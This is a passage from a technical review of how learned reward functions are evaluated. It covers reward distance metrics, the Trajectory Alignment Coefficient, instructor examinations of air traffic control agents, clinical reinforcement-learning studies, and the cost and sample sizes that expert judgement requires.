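An evaluator who has only recorded data may not know the rewards for most of the steps in EPIC's averages. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) illustrates this with a ten-by-ten grid, which has 100 states and so at least 10,000 conceivable moves between them. A controller that can only step to a neighbouring square makes fewer than 400 of these moves, however long it runs. Averages over so few moves can be very inaccurate, and the shaping terms may then fail to cancel. DARD needs fewer impossible moves but is still sensitive to gaps in the data.

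Their own distance, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), adds further averages to the canonical form so that it works with a wider range of samples. They tested it in seven settings, including the game StarCraft II and the hospital records in the MIMIC-IV database. SRRD was better than the older distances at recognising whether two rewards came from the same agent. It could be useful for clinical dosing, where trying out treatments just to fill gaps in the data would be unethical. But a distance that can tell agents apart may not predict how much return a policy would lose.

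Nyanhongo and colleagues object that estimating V for STARC can take almost as much computation as training a policy, which direct comparisons are supposed to avoid. This objection matters less to a team that has a simulator and trains policies anyway.

EPIC, DARD, STARC and SRRD all compare one reward function with another, so they cannot show whether a learned reward matches what an expert wants if the expert has never written down a reward function. A team could still use them to compare rewards learned from two experts. A large distance would suggest that the experts want different things, or that at least one of the rewards fits its expert poorly.

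### Accuracy on held-out preferences

The simplest measure that works with experts is accuracy on held-out preferences. The team sets aside some of the expert's preference labels, trains the reward on the rest, and counts how often the reward gives the higher return to the trajectory the expert preferred. Merk and colleagues' 60.7% for their hand-written drone formula is this kind of accuracy, although they did not fit the formula to labels.

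Wilde and Alonso-Mora note that such measures suit studies with real users because they need only the users' choices, but that they are indirect and depend on which test pairs are used. If every pair compares a good landing with a crash, almost any sensible reward will score well. Skalse and colleagues add that accuracy on a test set covers only trajectories like those in the set. Training a policy on the learned reward then pushes it towards the trajectories with the highest reward, which may look nothing like the test trajectories.

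### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani and colleagues proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) in their 2025 paper on reward design. It measures how far a reward function and an expert agree on the order of a set of trajectories. It is a version of Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the reward and the expert agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the expert's judgement. TAC is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for a fully reversed order.

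Suppose an expert compares ten pairs of flights and calls none of them a tie. The learned reward ranks seven pairs the same way as the expert, ranks two the opposite way and gives equal returns for one. TAC is then (7 − 2) / √(10 × 9) = 5 / √90, or about 0.53. Accuracy for the same pairs is 70% if the tie counts as a miss and 78% if the evaluator leaves it out.

When there are no ties, TAC equals twice the accuracy minus 1, so Merk and colleagues' 60.7% would correspond to a TAC of about 0.21. Guessing scores about 0 on this scale, which makes weak results easier to recognize. Both measures treat every disagreement as equally serious, so ranking a crash above a safe landing lowers the score no more than swapping two nearly identical landings.

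TAC can also account for risk if the expert judges sets of possible outcomes as well as single runs. In the toy driving task from Muslimani and colleagues, with a crash at −50, the reward ranks the safe trip, parking and the crash as most people would, so TAC is 1. But the reward also ranks a policy that crashes one time in ten above staying parked, while most people would choose to stay parked. Adding the risky policy to the list therefore leaves one of the six pairs in the wrong order, and TAC falls to (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. In practice, an expert would need to see many runs of the policy, or know its crash rate, to make this judgement.

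Shaping leaves TAC unchanged only if the trajectories in each pair start from the same state or the same distribution of starting states. The proof also assumes that trajectories never end. In a short clip, the return still includes part of the potential at the final state, so shaping can change the ranking of clips that end in different states. An evaluator should therefore prefer complete trajectories with matching starts to clips from the middle of different flights.

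The trajectories also need to be varied. Muslimani and colleagues suggest taking them from partly trained controllers with different reward functions, so that faults are more likely to show up. In their test task, scores from 12 trajectories had an average correlation of 0.83 with scores from 1,200.

### Choosing between rewards in Hungry-Thirsty

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether TAC helps people choose a reward function. They recruited 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners and used Hungry-Thirsty, a task on a four-by-four grid with food in one corner and water in another. The controller has to avoid hunger but can't eat while thirsty. The participants saw 12 trajectories ranked, supposedly by a domain expert, and then chose which of two reward functions better matched the expert's preferences.

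Each of the 11 participants worked under three conditions. When they saw only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time, and six of them did no better than guessing. They were right 93% of the time when they also saw the TAC scores, and 95% when they saw the scores and a plot of the two rankings. Their ratings of mental workload, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 with the reward functions alone to 1.96 with the scores and 1.83 with the scores and plot.

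The expert's ranking came from the task's own score, the number of steps without hunger. The study also used this score to judge which reward trained better policies, so it has the same circularity as the fast-jet experiments. It shows that practitioners can use TAC when the ranking is reliable, but not that a person's ranking would be reliable.

The choices were also easy for a measure of this kind. In 11 of the 12 pairs, the worse reward led to policies that avoided hunger for fewer than two steps on average, compared with about 30 to 52 steps for the better one. The best possible policy avoids hunger for about 96 steps. TAC helped people reject rewards that fail almost completely, but the study gives little evidence about whether it helps them choose between two good ones.

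### Tuning a reward for Lunar Lander

In a later study with a harder task, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to adjust the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander. In this simple simulation, a craft has to land between two flags. Five practitioners worked without TAC and six with it. After every change, both groups could see the returns of the two trajectories in each pair, so TAC only summarised information that everyone had.

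The researchers then trained controllers on each participant's final reward and counted landings on the pad. The average success rate was 0.63 with TAC and 0.20 without it. Workload was about 30% lower with TAC (2.81 versus 4.07 on the seven-point scale).

In this study, the "domain expert" was one of the paper's authors, who watched 148 pairs of video clips and gave preferences without seeing any scores. Using human preferences avoids the circularity of the earlier study, but an author is not a domain expert, and nobody checked the labels against a second judge's.

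The difference in landings depends on very few participants. Four of the five without TAC ended up with rewards that never produced a landing on the pad, and the fifth reached a landing rate of 99%. The published p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement. A two-sided test would give about 0.08. If one more person without TAC had done as well as the fifth, the one-sided value would have been about 0.13. The result is a good reason to run a larger study, but it can't establish how much TAC helps or whether it would help people who work with pilots or doctors.

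### Agreement without a good policy

The individual results also show that a reward can agree well with preferences and still train a bad policy. One participant's reward had a TAC of 0.68 and never led to a landing on the pad in 125 attempts. Another had a TAC of 0.62 and succeeded every time. If there were no ties, these scores correspond to accuracies of 84% and 81% in predicting the author's choices.

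The two rewards were also very similar. Both had a weight of −10 for a crash and 10 for a safe landing, and the same weights for distance and leg contact. They differed only in the smaller weights for tilt, speed and engine use. The alignment score that Wilde and Alonso-Mora criticise would be 0.998 for this pair.

A third participant rewarded only safe landings. This reward had a TAC of 0.73, but controllers trained on it reached the pad in 17% of attempts. They may have struggled to learn because they received no reward on the way down, or they may have landed safely in the wrong place, which earned the same reward. TAC cannot distinguish these explanations because it is computed from rankings of finished trajectories and involves no training.

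TAC was still informative at the extremes. The four rewards with the lowest scores (0.24 to 0.61) all failed completely, and the three with the highest (0.75 to 0.81) succeeded in at least 60% of attempts. In this small sample, TAC was more useful for rejecting rewards with low scores than for accepting rewards with middling ones.

### Training a reward to maximise TAC

Participants in the Lunar Lander study changed the weights dozens of times, with or without TAC. Muslimani and colleagues therefore developed Soft-TAC, which fits the reward to the preferences automatically. TAC itself changes in jumps as pairs switch order, so a learning algorithm cannot follow its slope. Soft-TAC replaces the count with a smooth curve:

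Soft-TAC = average of y × tanh(α × (G(A) − G(B)))

Here y is 1 if the judge preferred trajectory A and −1 if the judge preferred B. G is the return, and α controls how sharply the curve rises. As α grows, Soft-TAC approaches the ordinary TAC for pairs without ties.

The curve flattens when the gap in returns is large, so a label that strongly contradicts the current reward has almost no influence. The usual fitting method, based on the Bradley–Terry model, gives such labels the most influence. Muslimani and colleagues regard the flattening as protection against mistaken labels. They prove that random errors don't change the best solution if each label is more likely to be right than wrong. The proof applies as α grows without limit, but they used α = 1 in their experiments. Ignoring an expert's label is also risky when it strongly contradicts the reward, because the label may be a mistake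 or may be the only warning of a rare danger.

In Lunar Lander, rewards trained with Soft-TAC led to a landing rate of 0.70, compared with 0.50 for the usual method, a difference that could be due to chance. For a simulated hopping robot, the average return was 1,011 with Soft-TAC and 991 with the usual method, while policies trained on the true reward reached 2,540. The clearest gain was in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where lap times averaged 270.7 seconds, compared with 277.7, but the labels there came from a synthetic oracle based on lap times. A team that trains a reward this way would also need fresh labels to evaluate it, since the method is designed to produce a high TAC on the training labels.

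### The measures compared

None of these measures shows by itself that a reward is safe to train on. The measures that work with experts don't cover what happens in training, so a team would also have to train a new policy on the finished reward and have the policy's behaviour assessed.

| Measure | What it needs | What it misses | Can it be used with real experts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle regret ratio | True reward, trained policy and random policy | Faults in the true reward itself; behaviour in other conditions | No |
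| Alignment of weights | True weights for the same features | How much return a small error costs | No |
| EPIC | True reward; reward values for a wide range of steps | Which steps the system can make | Only to compare two learned rewards |
| DARD | True reward; a model of how the system moves | Any guaranteed limit on lost return | Only to compare two learned rewards |
| STARC | True reward; samples from the system and estimates of V | The real size of the distance, when noisy samples inflate it | Only to compare two learned rewards |
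| SRRD | True reward; a limited sample of steps | How much return a policy would lose | Only to compare two learned rewards |
| Held-out accuracy | Preference labels kept out of training | Trajectories unlike the test pairs; how serious each error is | Yes |
| TAC | Preferences or a ranking, ideally for runs with matching starts | Trajectories unlike those ranked; how serious each error is; whether training will succeed | Yes |

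## How do domain experts assess the behaviour a reward produces?

A reward that agrees well with people's preferences can still produce a bad policy, so someone qualified in the task has to watch what the policy does. Carvell and colleagues developed a procedure for this in air traffic control, based on the examination that NATS gives its trainees. Neither of the two automatic controllers they tested used a learned reward, so the study has no results about such rewards.

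Hawk and Falcon are automated air traffic controllers, which the researchers call agents. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from interviews with experts, instructors' comments and training materials. Falcon represents each aircraft's route as a series of waypoints and heights, and improves the routes with an optimisation algorithm. Instructors grade what happens to the traffic, so they could grade an agent trained on a learned reward in the same way.

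### A trainee course adapted for software

NATS teaches new controllers the basics in a five-month course. Trainees do about 30 simulator exercises in which they direct traffic through Medway, an invented piece of airspace, while someone else plays the pilots. An instructor grades each exercise on six competencies. Safety means keeping aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and making sure they will stay apart. Controlling covers the quality of the instructions, such as accurate turns and well-timed climbs. Planning means anticipating how the traffic will interact, and coordination means passing aircraft to neighbouring sectors at the agreed place and height. The other two are communication and human factors, the latter of which includes resilience after a mistake.

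British law sets the requirements for this training, and an internal NATS document links them to 39 objectives that instructors can assess in practical exercises. Carvell and colleagues held 15 workshops with working controllers and instructors to decide which objectives should apply to an agent. They left out communication and human factors, and simplified coordination by fixing the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance. The developers could not write the standard to suit the agents, because it existed first, but choosing the objectives gave the team some influence over the assessment.

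The agents work in BluebirdDT, a simulation of British airspace. Developers can run the about 30 practice exercises as often as they like, but the examination exercises stay hidden, as they do for human trainees. In the examination, an agent handles three 30-minute exercises while an instructor watches. The instructor writes a report on each run and grades each competency as fully achieved, mostly achieved (minor errors), partly achieved (significant errors and cause for concern) or not achieved.

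A separate, certified assessor then reads the reports together and marks each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. An agent passes only if every competency is satisfactory. The assessor examines the reasons for each grade below the top one, because a repeated flaw matters more than an isolated slip. For example, if two agents both get "mostly achieved" for planning in all three exercises, the assessor may pass the one that made three unrelated small errors and fail the one that made the same error each time.

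### How well the instructors agree

A grade is of little use if another instructor would give a very different one. To measure inter-rater reliability, Carvell and colleagues replayed recordings of human trainees and of the agents in the same simulator. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 scenarios of about thirty minutes.

Spearman's rho measures how similarly two instructors rank the runs. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The mean across instructors was 0.59. Kendall's W, which measures agreement in the whole group on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.64. The higher figure does not indicate stronger agreement. With m raters and no ties, the two are linked by this formula:

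mean rho = (m × W − 1) / (m − 1)

For seven raters and a W of 0.64, the mean rho is (7 × 0.64 − 1) / (7 − 1), or 0.58, which is almost exactly the reported value.

Carvell and colleagues also shuffled the instructors' scores many times and recalculated both statistics. The shuffled scores agreed far less than the real ones, so chance does not explain the agreement. But the agreement is only moderate. If the underlying scores followed a bell curve, two instructors with a rho of 0.59 would put a random pair of runs in the same order about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. A reward that perfectly reproduced one instructor's preferences would therefore often contradict another's, especially for runs of similar quality.

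Rankings also don't show differences in strictness. If one instructor marks every run one grade lower than another, their rho is still 1. Carvell and colleagues calculated other statistics that account for strictness and say the results were similar, but they published no figures. They also compared individual grades with the most common grade for the same competency, and found that instructors graded machines as consistently as they graded trainees. This is reassuring, because an agent's unfamiliar style could have made its runs harder to grade. But the instructors could still share a prejudice, since they would agree with one another even if they were all too harsh on machines. Carvell and colleagues do not report hiding from the instructors which runs were human.

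### Checking the simulator

Designers of examination exercises put particular aircraft in conflict. If an aircraft climbs faster in BluebirdDT than in the college's simulator, the conflict may disappear, making the exercise easier. Carvell and colleagues therefore fed BluebirdDT instructions that trainees had issued at the college and compared the resulting flight paths.

The researchers had recordings of 18, 16 and 12 sessions of the three exercises. The mean horizontal error ranged from 0.17 to 0.26 nautical miles, and the mean vertical error from 10 to 37 feet. Instructors had suggested limits of 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet, half the required separation. Between 92.1% and 100% of the aircraft stayed within these limits, and the researchers checked the rest by hand to make sure no conflict had appeared or disappeared. The instructions came from human trainees, so the check is less informative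 about an agent that issues unusual instructions.

### How Hawk and Falcon did

Carvell and colleagues report the assessor's final grades for two rounds of tests. Here "pass" stands for satisfactory and "fail" for unsatisfactory:

| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
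| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

After the January examination, the assessor noted three cases in which Hawk's aircraft did not reach their agreed exit heights, and described Hawk's plans as short-term. The developers could not have learned what to change from the grades alone. They used these comments to change Hawk's rules so that it prioritised exit heights, spotted conflicts earlier and positioned aircraft in advance. In August, every aircraft left at the right height.

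However, the August result may overstate the improvement. The study describes only one set of three examination exercises, and the developers had read comments on the agents' performance in January. If Hawk took the same exercises again, some of the changes may have suited those exercises more than air traffic in general.

Falcon passed only one competency, coordination, and its developers had required every plan to reach the agreed exit. Its individual grades for controlling were lower than Hawk's. Carvell and colleagues explain that Falcon looks for highly optimised routes, whereas the course teaches orderly, repeatable methods. Some of the marks are therefore for working the way people are taught to work. An unfamiliar route may be an improvement, but it may also be a hazard if a colleague has to take over, and the grades do not show which it is.

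An agent can also fail for reasons unrelated to what it is trying to achieve. In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by CANSO, an association of air navigation providers, Richard Cannon of NATS says that in the first trials the team had to limit how far ahead one unnamed agent could plan so that it could keep up with an examination in real time. He says this made the agent struggle with long-term planning and fail. He blames a lack of processing power and thinks the design is sound, although only a retest could confirm this. A policy trained on a good learned reward could fail an examination in the same way, and the team might wrongly blame the reward.

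### Safe distances but a fail on safety

In Falcon's three runs, every aircraft kept the required separation. Falcon still failed on safety because in several situations it had not ensured that the aircraft would stay apart. Hawk also maintained separation, but the assessor's comments list one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation.

The course teaches controllers to give instructions that keep aircraft safe even if the controller says nothing more. For example, if a climbing aircraft is in conflict with one above it, the controller can stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft. The two will then stay apart without anyone having to step in later, even if the controller's attention is elsewhere.

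The plan also has to allow for wind and slow responses from pilots. An aircraft flying at 450 knots covers 2.5 nautical miles in 20 seconds. If a plan leaves a 6-mile gap and relies on a turn at a particular moment, a pilot who turns 20 seconds late could reduce the gap to as little as 3.5 miles, well below the minimum. But if the pilot in the exercise turns on time, the recording shows a safe distance throughout.

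A synthetic oracle that penalised only lost separation would have passed Falcon. It would have rated Falcon's run and an excellent controller's run as equally safe, so a reward learned from its labels would not have favoured the better method. Rewarding extra distance would not solve the problem. The aircraft held 1,000 feet below another is safe with only the minimum separation, while an aircraft that passes 7 miles away because its pilot happened to turn promptly is less protected despite the greater distance.

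A program could come closer to the instructors' standard by simulating, from each moment of a run, what would happen without further instructions under different winds and pilot delays. But someone would first have to know that this is what safety means in air traffic control. Carvell and colleagues argue that research on automating the task has suffered from such simplifications.

The instructors' judgement shows that Falcon fell short of a professional standard, but it does not prove that Falcon was dangerous. Carvell and colleagues report no test of whether its plans would have led to a loss of separation in less favourable conditions. They could run such a test, since BluebirdDT already supports flights with random variation.

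### From instructors' comments to a reward function

Carvell and colleagues plan to turn this kind of feedback into numerical objectives and reward functions, train agents on these functions, and have experts judge the resulting behaviour. The experts' judgements would show where to revise the functions. Carvell and colleagues cite *Towards Transparent AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) as initial work on this plan. The team's reinforcement-learning agents in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026) use a hand-written reward, a weighted sum of penalties and bonuses. The team chose the weights by testing different settings against three success criteria built into the reward.

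One of these penalties discourages the agent from issuing commands too often. The penalty fades slowly after each command, so the agent loses least by issuing commands in bursts. An instructor could judge whether this is good practice. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes plans for instructors to assess another of the project's agents under the same framework, and human-likeness is one of the things they will consider.

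In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud as they watched the agents Hawk and Falcon. The display marked the other aircraft that each agent treated as relevant to its decision and, for Falcon, the planned routes. The findings are preliminary and concern transparency, not reward functions, but they illustrate what experts' comments can add to a grade.

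In one case, Hawk treated an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was behind it. The controllers disagreed because the difference in speed was only 12 knots. The faster aircraft would gain one nautical mile every five minutes, so a 10-mile gap would take 25 minutes to shrink to the 5-mile minimum. The controllers' comment identified the specific mistake, which a low grade alone would not have done. A developer could respond by changing how a reward function treats aircraft that are catching up slowly.

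One controller also said they became steadily more negative about an agent after seeing it repeat a mistake. This is reasonable when deciding whether to trust a system, but a problem if each grade is supposed to describe a single run, because the same run might get a lower grade if the assessor saw it last instead of first.

### Intensive care and insulin

In medicine, experts more often supply the data for a reward than assess the resulting policy. *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (Yu, Liu and Zhao, 2019) inferred a reward from clinicians' recorded decisions, an approach that assumes those decisions were close to the best possible. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) used a learned reward for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and used past patient records to estimate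 how well the resulting policies would perform.

Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) had clinicians check their method in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*. A language model read patients' discharge summaries and scored each case from 1 to 5 by how the patient had fared. The researchers turned differences in score into preference labels, fitted a reward to them and trained a policy that sets doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Three clinicians also scored 150 of the summaries. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.917 among the clinicians and 0.910 between them and the language model.

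The clinicians' Spearman correlation with one another was 0.931, far above the air traffic instructors' 0.59, but the clinicians had an easier task. Scores of 1 and 2 were for patients who died and scores of 3 to 5 for survivors, so the outcome given in the summary narrowed the choice to two or three scores. The instructors had to judge the quality of half an hour of decisions. A patient can also recover despite poor dosing, so the clinicians' agreement about how patients fared does not show that the reward favours good treatment.

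Tan and colleagues assessed the policy without asking clinicians to grade it. For every four hours of treatment, they compared the policy's doses with those the patient had received, each on a five-level scale:

distance = √((difference in fluid level)² + (difference in drug level)²)

If the policy recommended levels 2 and 1 and the patient received 3 and 3, the distance between the recommendation and the treatment is √5, or about 2.2. The researchers then tested whether patients whose treatment was further from the policy's recommendations did worse, after adjusting for factors such as age and initial severity. For each standard deviation increase in distance, the odds of death were about 1.6 times as high, and patients had 0.84 fewer days alive without organ support in the first week. Distance from a policy trained only to prevent deaths had a similar association with mortality but a weaker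 one with organ support.

This pattern could arise even if the policy's advice were no better than the clinicians' decisions. Patients who deteriorate receive more treatment and are more likely to die. A policy that recommends moderate doses will therefore recommend doses far from those these patients received. Adjusting for patients' initial condition does not remove the effect of later deterioration. Tan and colleagues say their results are associations and do not show that following the policy would help.

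*On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) shows why resemblance to clinicians is also an incomplete test. Two sedation policies each stayed, on average, within clinicians' usual dose range, but mortality was lower among patients whose treatment was closer to one policy and higher among those whose treatment was closer to the other. A clinician reviewing individual recommendations might be able to identify where the policies differed and which was right. No known intensive-care study has had clinicians grade a policy trained on a learned reward.

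*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* comes closer in design, although it provides evidence about how experts judge insulin doses, not about learned rewards. An expert panel evaluated the doses that a reinforcement-learning system and 15 physicians (five junior, five intermediate and five senior) recommended for 40 patients, with 226 dosing decisions in all. The system's doses differed from the panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior physicians, 1.27 for the intermediate group and 0.95 for senior physicians.

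Comparing the system with physicians of different levels of experience makes its average error of 1.18 units easier to interpret. But the average weights too much and too little insulin equally, even though an overdose can cause dangerously low blood sugar within hours. It also counts any departure from the panel's dose as an error, even if the different dose would have been better for the patient.

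### Surgery and driving

Karimi, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery*, learned a reward for a surgical robot that separates tissue with an electrically heated tool. In the simulated experiments, a hand-written function ranked the training runs. It depends only on the distance from the tool to the nearest point where tissue is attached:

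reward = 1 / (distance² + a small constant)

The formula omits force on the tissue, burns to healthy tissue and bleeding, so it could rank a careless run above a careful one, as could a score based only on the distance between aircraft. It did help to test the learning method. Policies trained on the learned reward did 64% and 45% better in two tasks than policies that only imitated the demonstrations.

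Karimi and colleagues then tried the method on cattle muscle with a physical robot, which succeeded in five of seven trials. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 29% to 96%. A success count also doesn't show how a surgeon would rate the work in the successful trials.

Driving examiners, like the instructors at NATS, already have a marking scheme and experience applying it, but neither *Assisted Robust Reward Design* nor the Gran Turismo experiment by Muslimani and colleagues used examiners to grade the driving.

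Pilots can also contribute before training begins. For *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), experienced test pilots flew manoeuvres in an advanced simulator, and the researchers built a reward from the difference between the controller's flight and the pilots' at each moment. Such a reward measures how closely the controller imitates the pilots, so it would penalise a controller that flew the same manoeuvre equally well but started a second later, a delay an examiner might not notice.

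### A protocol for learned rewards

The air traffic study contains most of what a team would need for an expert assessment of a learned reward, but not all in the same experiment:

| Element | What it guards against | In the air traffic study |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out exercises | Developers tuning the system to the test | Yes, though possibly reused in the second round |
| Human and machine runs mixed together | Grades with no human standard for comparison | In the reliability test only |
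| Concealed source | Prejudice for or against machines | Not reported |
| Rubric | Assessors grading different qualities | Yes, with four grades for each competency |
| Written reasons | Verdicts that nobody can check or act on | Yes, for each examination run |
| Independent raters | Results that depend on one person's taste | At least seven per scenario in the reliability test |

A team can conceal the source of each run by replaying all the runs in the same display, with the same level of detail. An agent's style may still reveal it, so a useful check is to ask the raters afterwards which runs they think were human. Each rater should also see the runs in a different random order, which limits the effect of growing irritation with one agent. The people who supplied the training labels should not be the only judges, as happened in the drone study by Merk and colleagues, where a single annotator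 did both.

Assessing a learned reward also requires a policy trained on a different reward for comparison. Tan and colleagues used the same training algorithm, network design and settings for every reward they compared, so that differences between the policies would reflect the rewards. Experts could assess policies trained in the same way, with several training runs for each reward, because a single run may turn out unusually well or badly. If every policy gets poor grades, including one trained on a trusted reward, the cause may be the algorithm or the available computing power.

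The results also depend on which cases the experts grade. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios based on an automatic system for sepsis treatment. The researchers chose half of them to include cases where the system's fluid and drug doses both matched what clinicians had given, and cases where only one of the two matched. Grades for a learned reward are most informative where policies disagree, but a test made up only of disagreements would overstate how often they occur. A team should therefore report disagreements separately from a random sample.

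Some runs should contain planted faults. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a simulation in which clinicians received deliberately unsafe recommendations that an independent panel of intensive-care specialists had checked beforehand. The same technique can test the assessors. If they give good grades to a run with a known dangerous error, their approval of the learned policy means little. The panel is important because, as the study acknowledges, sepsis has no undisputed correct treatment, and a recommendation that most clinicians would reject may occasionally be the better one.

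## What does expert evaluation cost, and how many judgements are enough?

An expert assessment needs qualified people, suitable exercises and a realistic simulator. Researchers rarely publish the full cost, but several studies give enough detail to work out the hours. The number of judgements a team needs depends on how small a difference it wants to detect and how much its experts disagree.

### Hours and fees

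Carvell and colleagues' test of the air traffic instructors' consistency took at least 66.5 hours of viewing (19 runs × 7 instructors × 0.5 hours). The three examinations of the agents Hawk and Falcon took about 4.5 hours in total.

Few studies report what they paid experts. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a study of software that helps pilots decide where to divert after an incident, paid each pilot 150 euros for about 90 minutes, or 100 euros an hour. It described this rate as typical because pilots are hard to recruit. At that rate, the 425 hours of labelling that the fast-jet experiments might have needed would cost 42,500 euros. No known study reports an hourly fee for clinicians or professional drivers who assessed a controller's behaviour.

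Money does not always make experts easier to recruit. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025), a test of a cockpit assistant, had difficulty recruiting licensed pilots and included only eight in its quantitative part, five of them recreational flyers. *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (2023) recruited 152 US airport security officers. The researchers could not pay the officers, who were federal employees, so they offered refreshments and spent 11 days collecting data at three airports.

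Crowd workers can supply far more judgements. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, compared human and oracle labels for a simulated walking figure. Their 2,033 participants gave an average of 138 judgements each, or about 280,000 in total. These covered only about 6,000 pairs because the study asked for 50 judgements per pair. The researchers paid for each pair according to how long they expected it to take, but do not give the rate.

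Collecting many human judgements can take a lot of time, as two other projects show. Ten annotators rated computer-generated driving videos for *WorldLens* (2025). For *OSReward* (2026), annotators judged recordings of programs operating a computer, and two senior reviewers discussed the cases where the annotators disagreed.

| Study | Evaluators | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carvell and colleagues | At least 7 instructors per run | At least 66.5 hours | Calculated, viewing only |
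| *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* | 38 physicians | About 38 hours | Calculated from one-hour sessions |
| *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* | 152 security officers | About 193 hours | Calculated from a 76-minute average |
| Metcalf and colleagues | 2,033 crowd workers | About 230 to 390 hours | Calculated, assuming 3 to 5 seconds per judgement |
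| *WorldLens* | 10 annotators | Over 930 hours | Reported |
| *OSReward* | Annotators and senior reviewers | About 800 hours | Reported |

The number of judgements produced per hour varies widely between studies. For WorldLens, 930 hours produced about 26,000 ratings, at just over two minutes per rating. The 66.5 hours of air traffic viewing produced 133 graded runs, at half an hour per run.

### What viewing time leaves out

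Before the air traffic tests, Carvell and colleagues held their 15 workshops over a year. If five people had spent three hours at each, the workshops would have taken 225 person-hours, more than three times the viewing time. Instructors also needed a briefing on which parts of the usual course did not apply and had to write reports after the examination runs. The researchers used seven months of training records to check the simulator. NATS already had the exercises, marking scheme and instructors, which most teams would have to create or find.

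The intensive-care simulation needed a mannequin, a patient chart and a room set up as a ward. One researcher played the nurse and another recorded the answers, so the sessions probably took more of the researchers' time than the physicians'. Specialists outside the experiment tried the scenarios beforehand. The researchers allowed 45 minutes of each hour-long session for the six patients.

Much of this preparation happens only once. Once the exercises and simulator exist, examining another air traffic agent takes an hour and a half of viewing, plus the reports and the assessor's time. A team that expects to revise its reward several times can therefore spread the initial work over several evaluations.

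### How many pairs?

Suppose an expert compares 150 pairs of flights, and the learned reward agrees with the expert on 80% of them. The 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 150) = 0.064

The true agreement rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 74% to 86%. Halving the margin would take four times as many pairs.

Distinguishing between two rewards takes more. Suppose one agrees with experts 80% of the time and the other 85%, and the team tests each on its own set of pairs. With the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power), the number of pairs per reward is:

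n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 900

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the power. The team would need about 1,800 judgements in total. If the rates were 80% and 90%, about 200 pairs per reward would be enough.

Testing both rewards on the same pairs needs fewer judgements, because each one counts for both rewards and differences in difficulty between two sets of pairs no longer matter. Suppose only the better reward is right on 10% of pairs, and only the worse one is right on 5%. The number of pairs is then:

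n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 + 0.05) / 0.05² ≈ 470

The expert may not have to judge all 470 pairs. If there are no ties, the two rewards predict the same winner on 85% of the pairs, and the expert's answers on those pairs cannot favour either reward. The team can compute the predictions first and show the expert only the 70 or so pairs where the rewards' predictions differ. This would show which reward agrees better with the expert, but not how well either agrees overall.

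These calculations assume independent pairs. In the fast-jet study by Bewley and colleagues, each flight appeared in ten comparisons on average, so one unusual flight could affect all ten. Pairs from the same scenario cause a similar problem. Suppose 150 pairs come from 15 scenarios, with ten pairs in each, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.1. The 150 pairs then provide only as much information as 150 / (1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 79, independent pairs, and the margin of error grows from 6 to 9 points.

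Disagreement among experts also limits the agreement rate a scorer can reach. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) describes a test of an automatic scorer, JEV, on political-science texts. Two human judgements of the same pair matched 75.2% of the time, so no scorer could have agreed with more than 87.1% of the judgements. JEV agreed with 80.1%, 7 percentage points below that maximum.

The limit may be lower in air traffic control. If the instructors' scores follow a bell curve, even a reward that perfectly reproduced their average would order two runs the same way as a single instructor only about 78% of the time, so a target of 80% agreement with individual instructors would be unreachable.

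### How many experts?

Averaging several experts' grades reduces the effect of individual errors. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how reliable the average of k raters is, given the reliability r of one:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For r = 0.59, the average grade from three raters has a reliability of 1.77 / 2.18, or about 0.81. With seven raters, it is 4.13 / 4.54, or about 0.91, so the average grades from two separate panels of seven should correlate at about that level.

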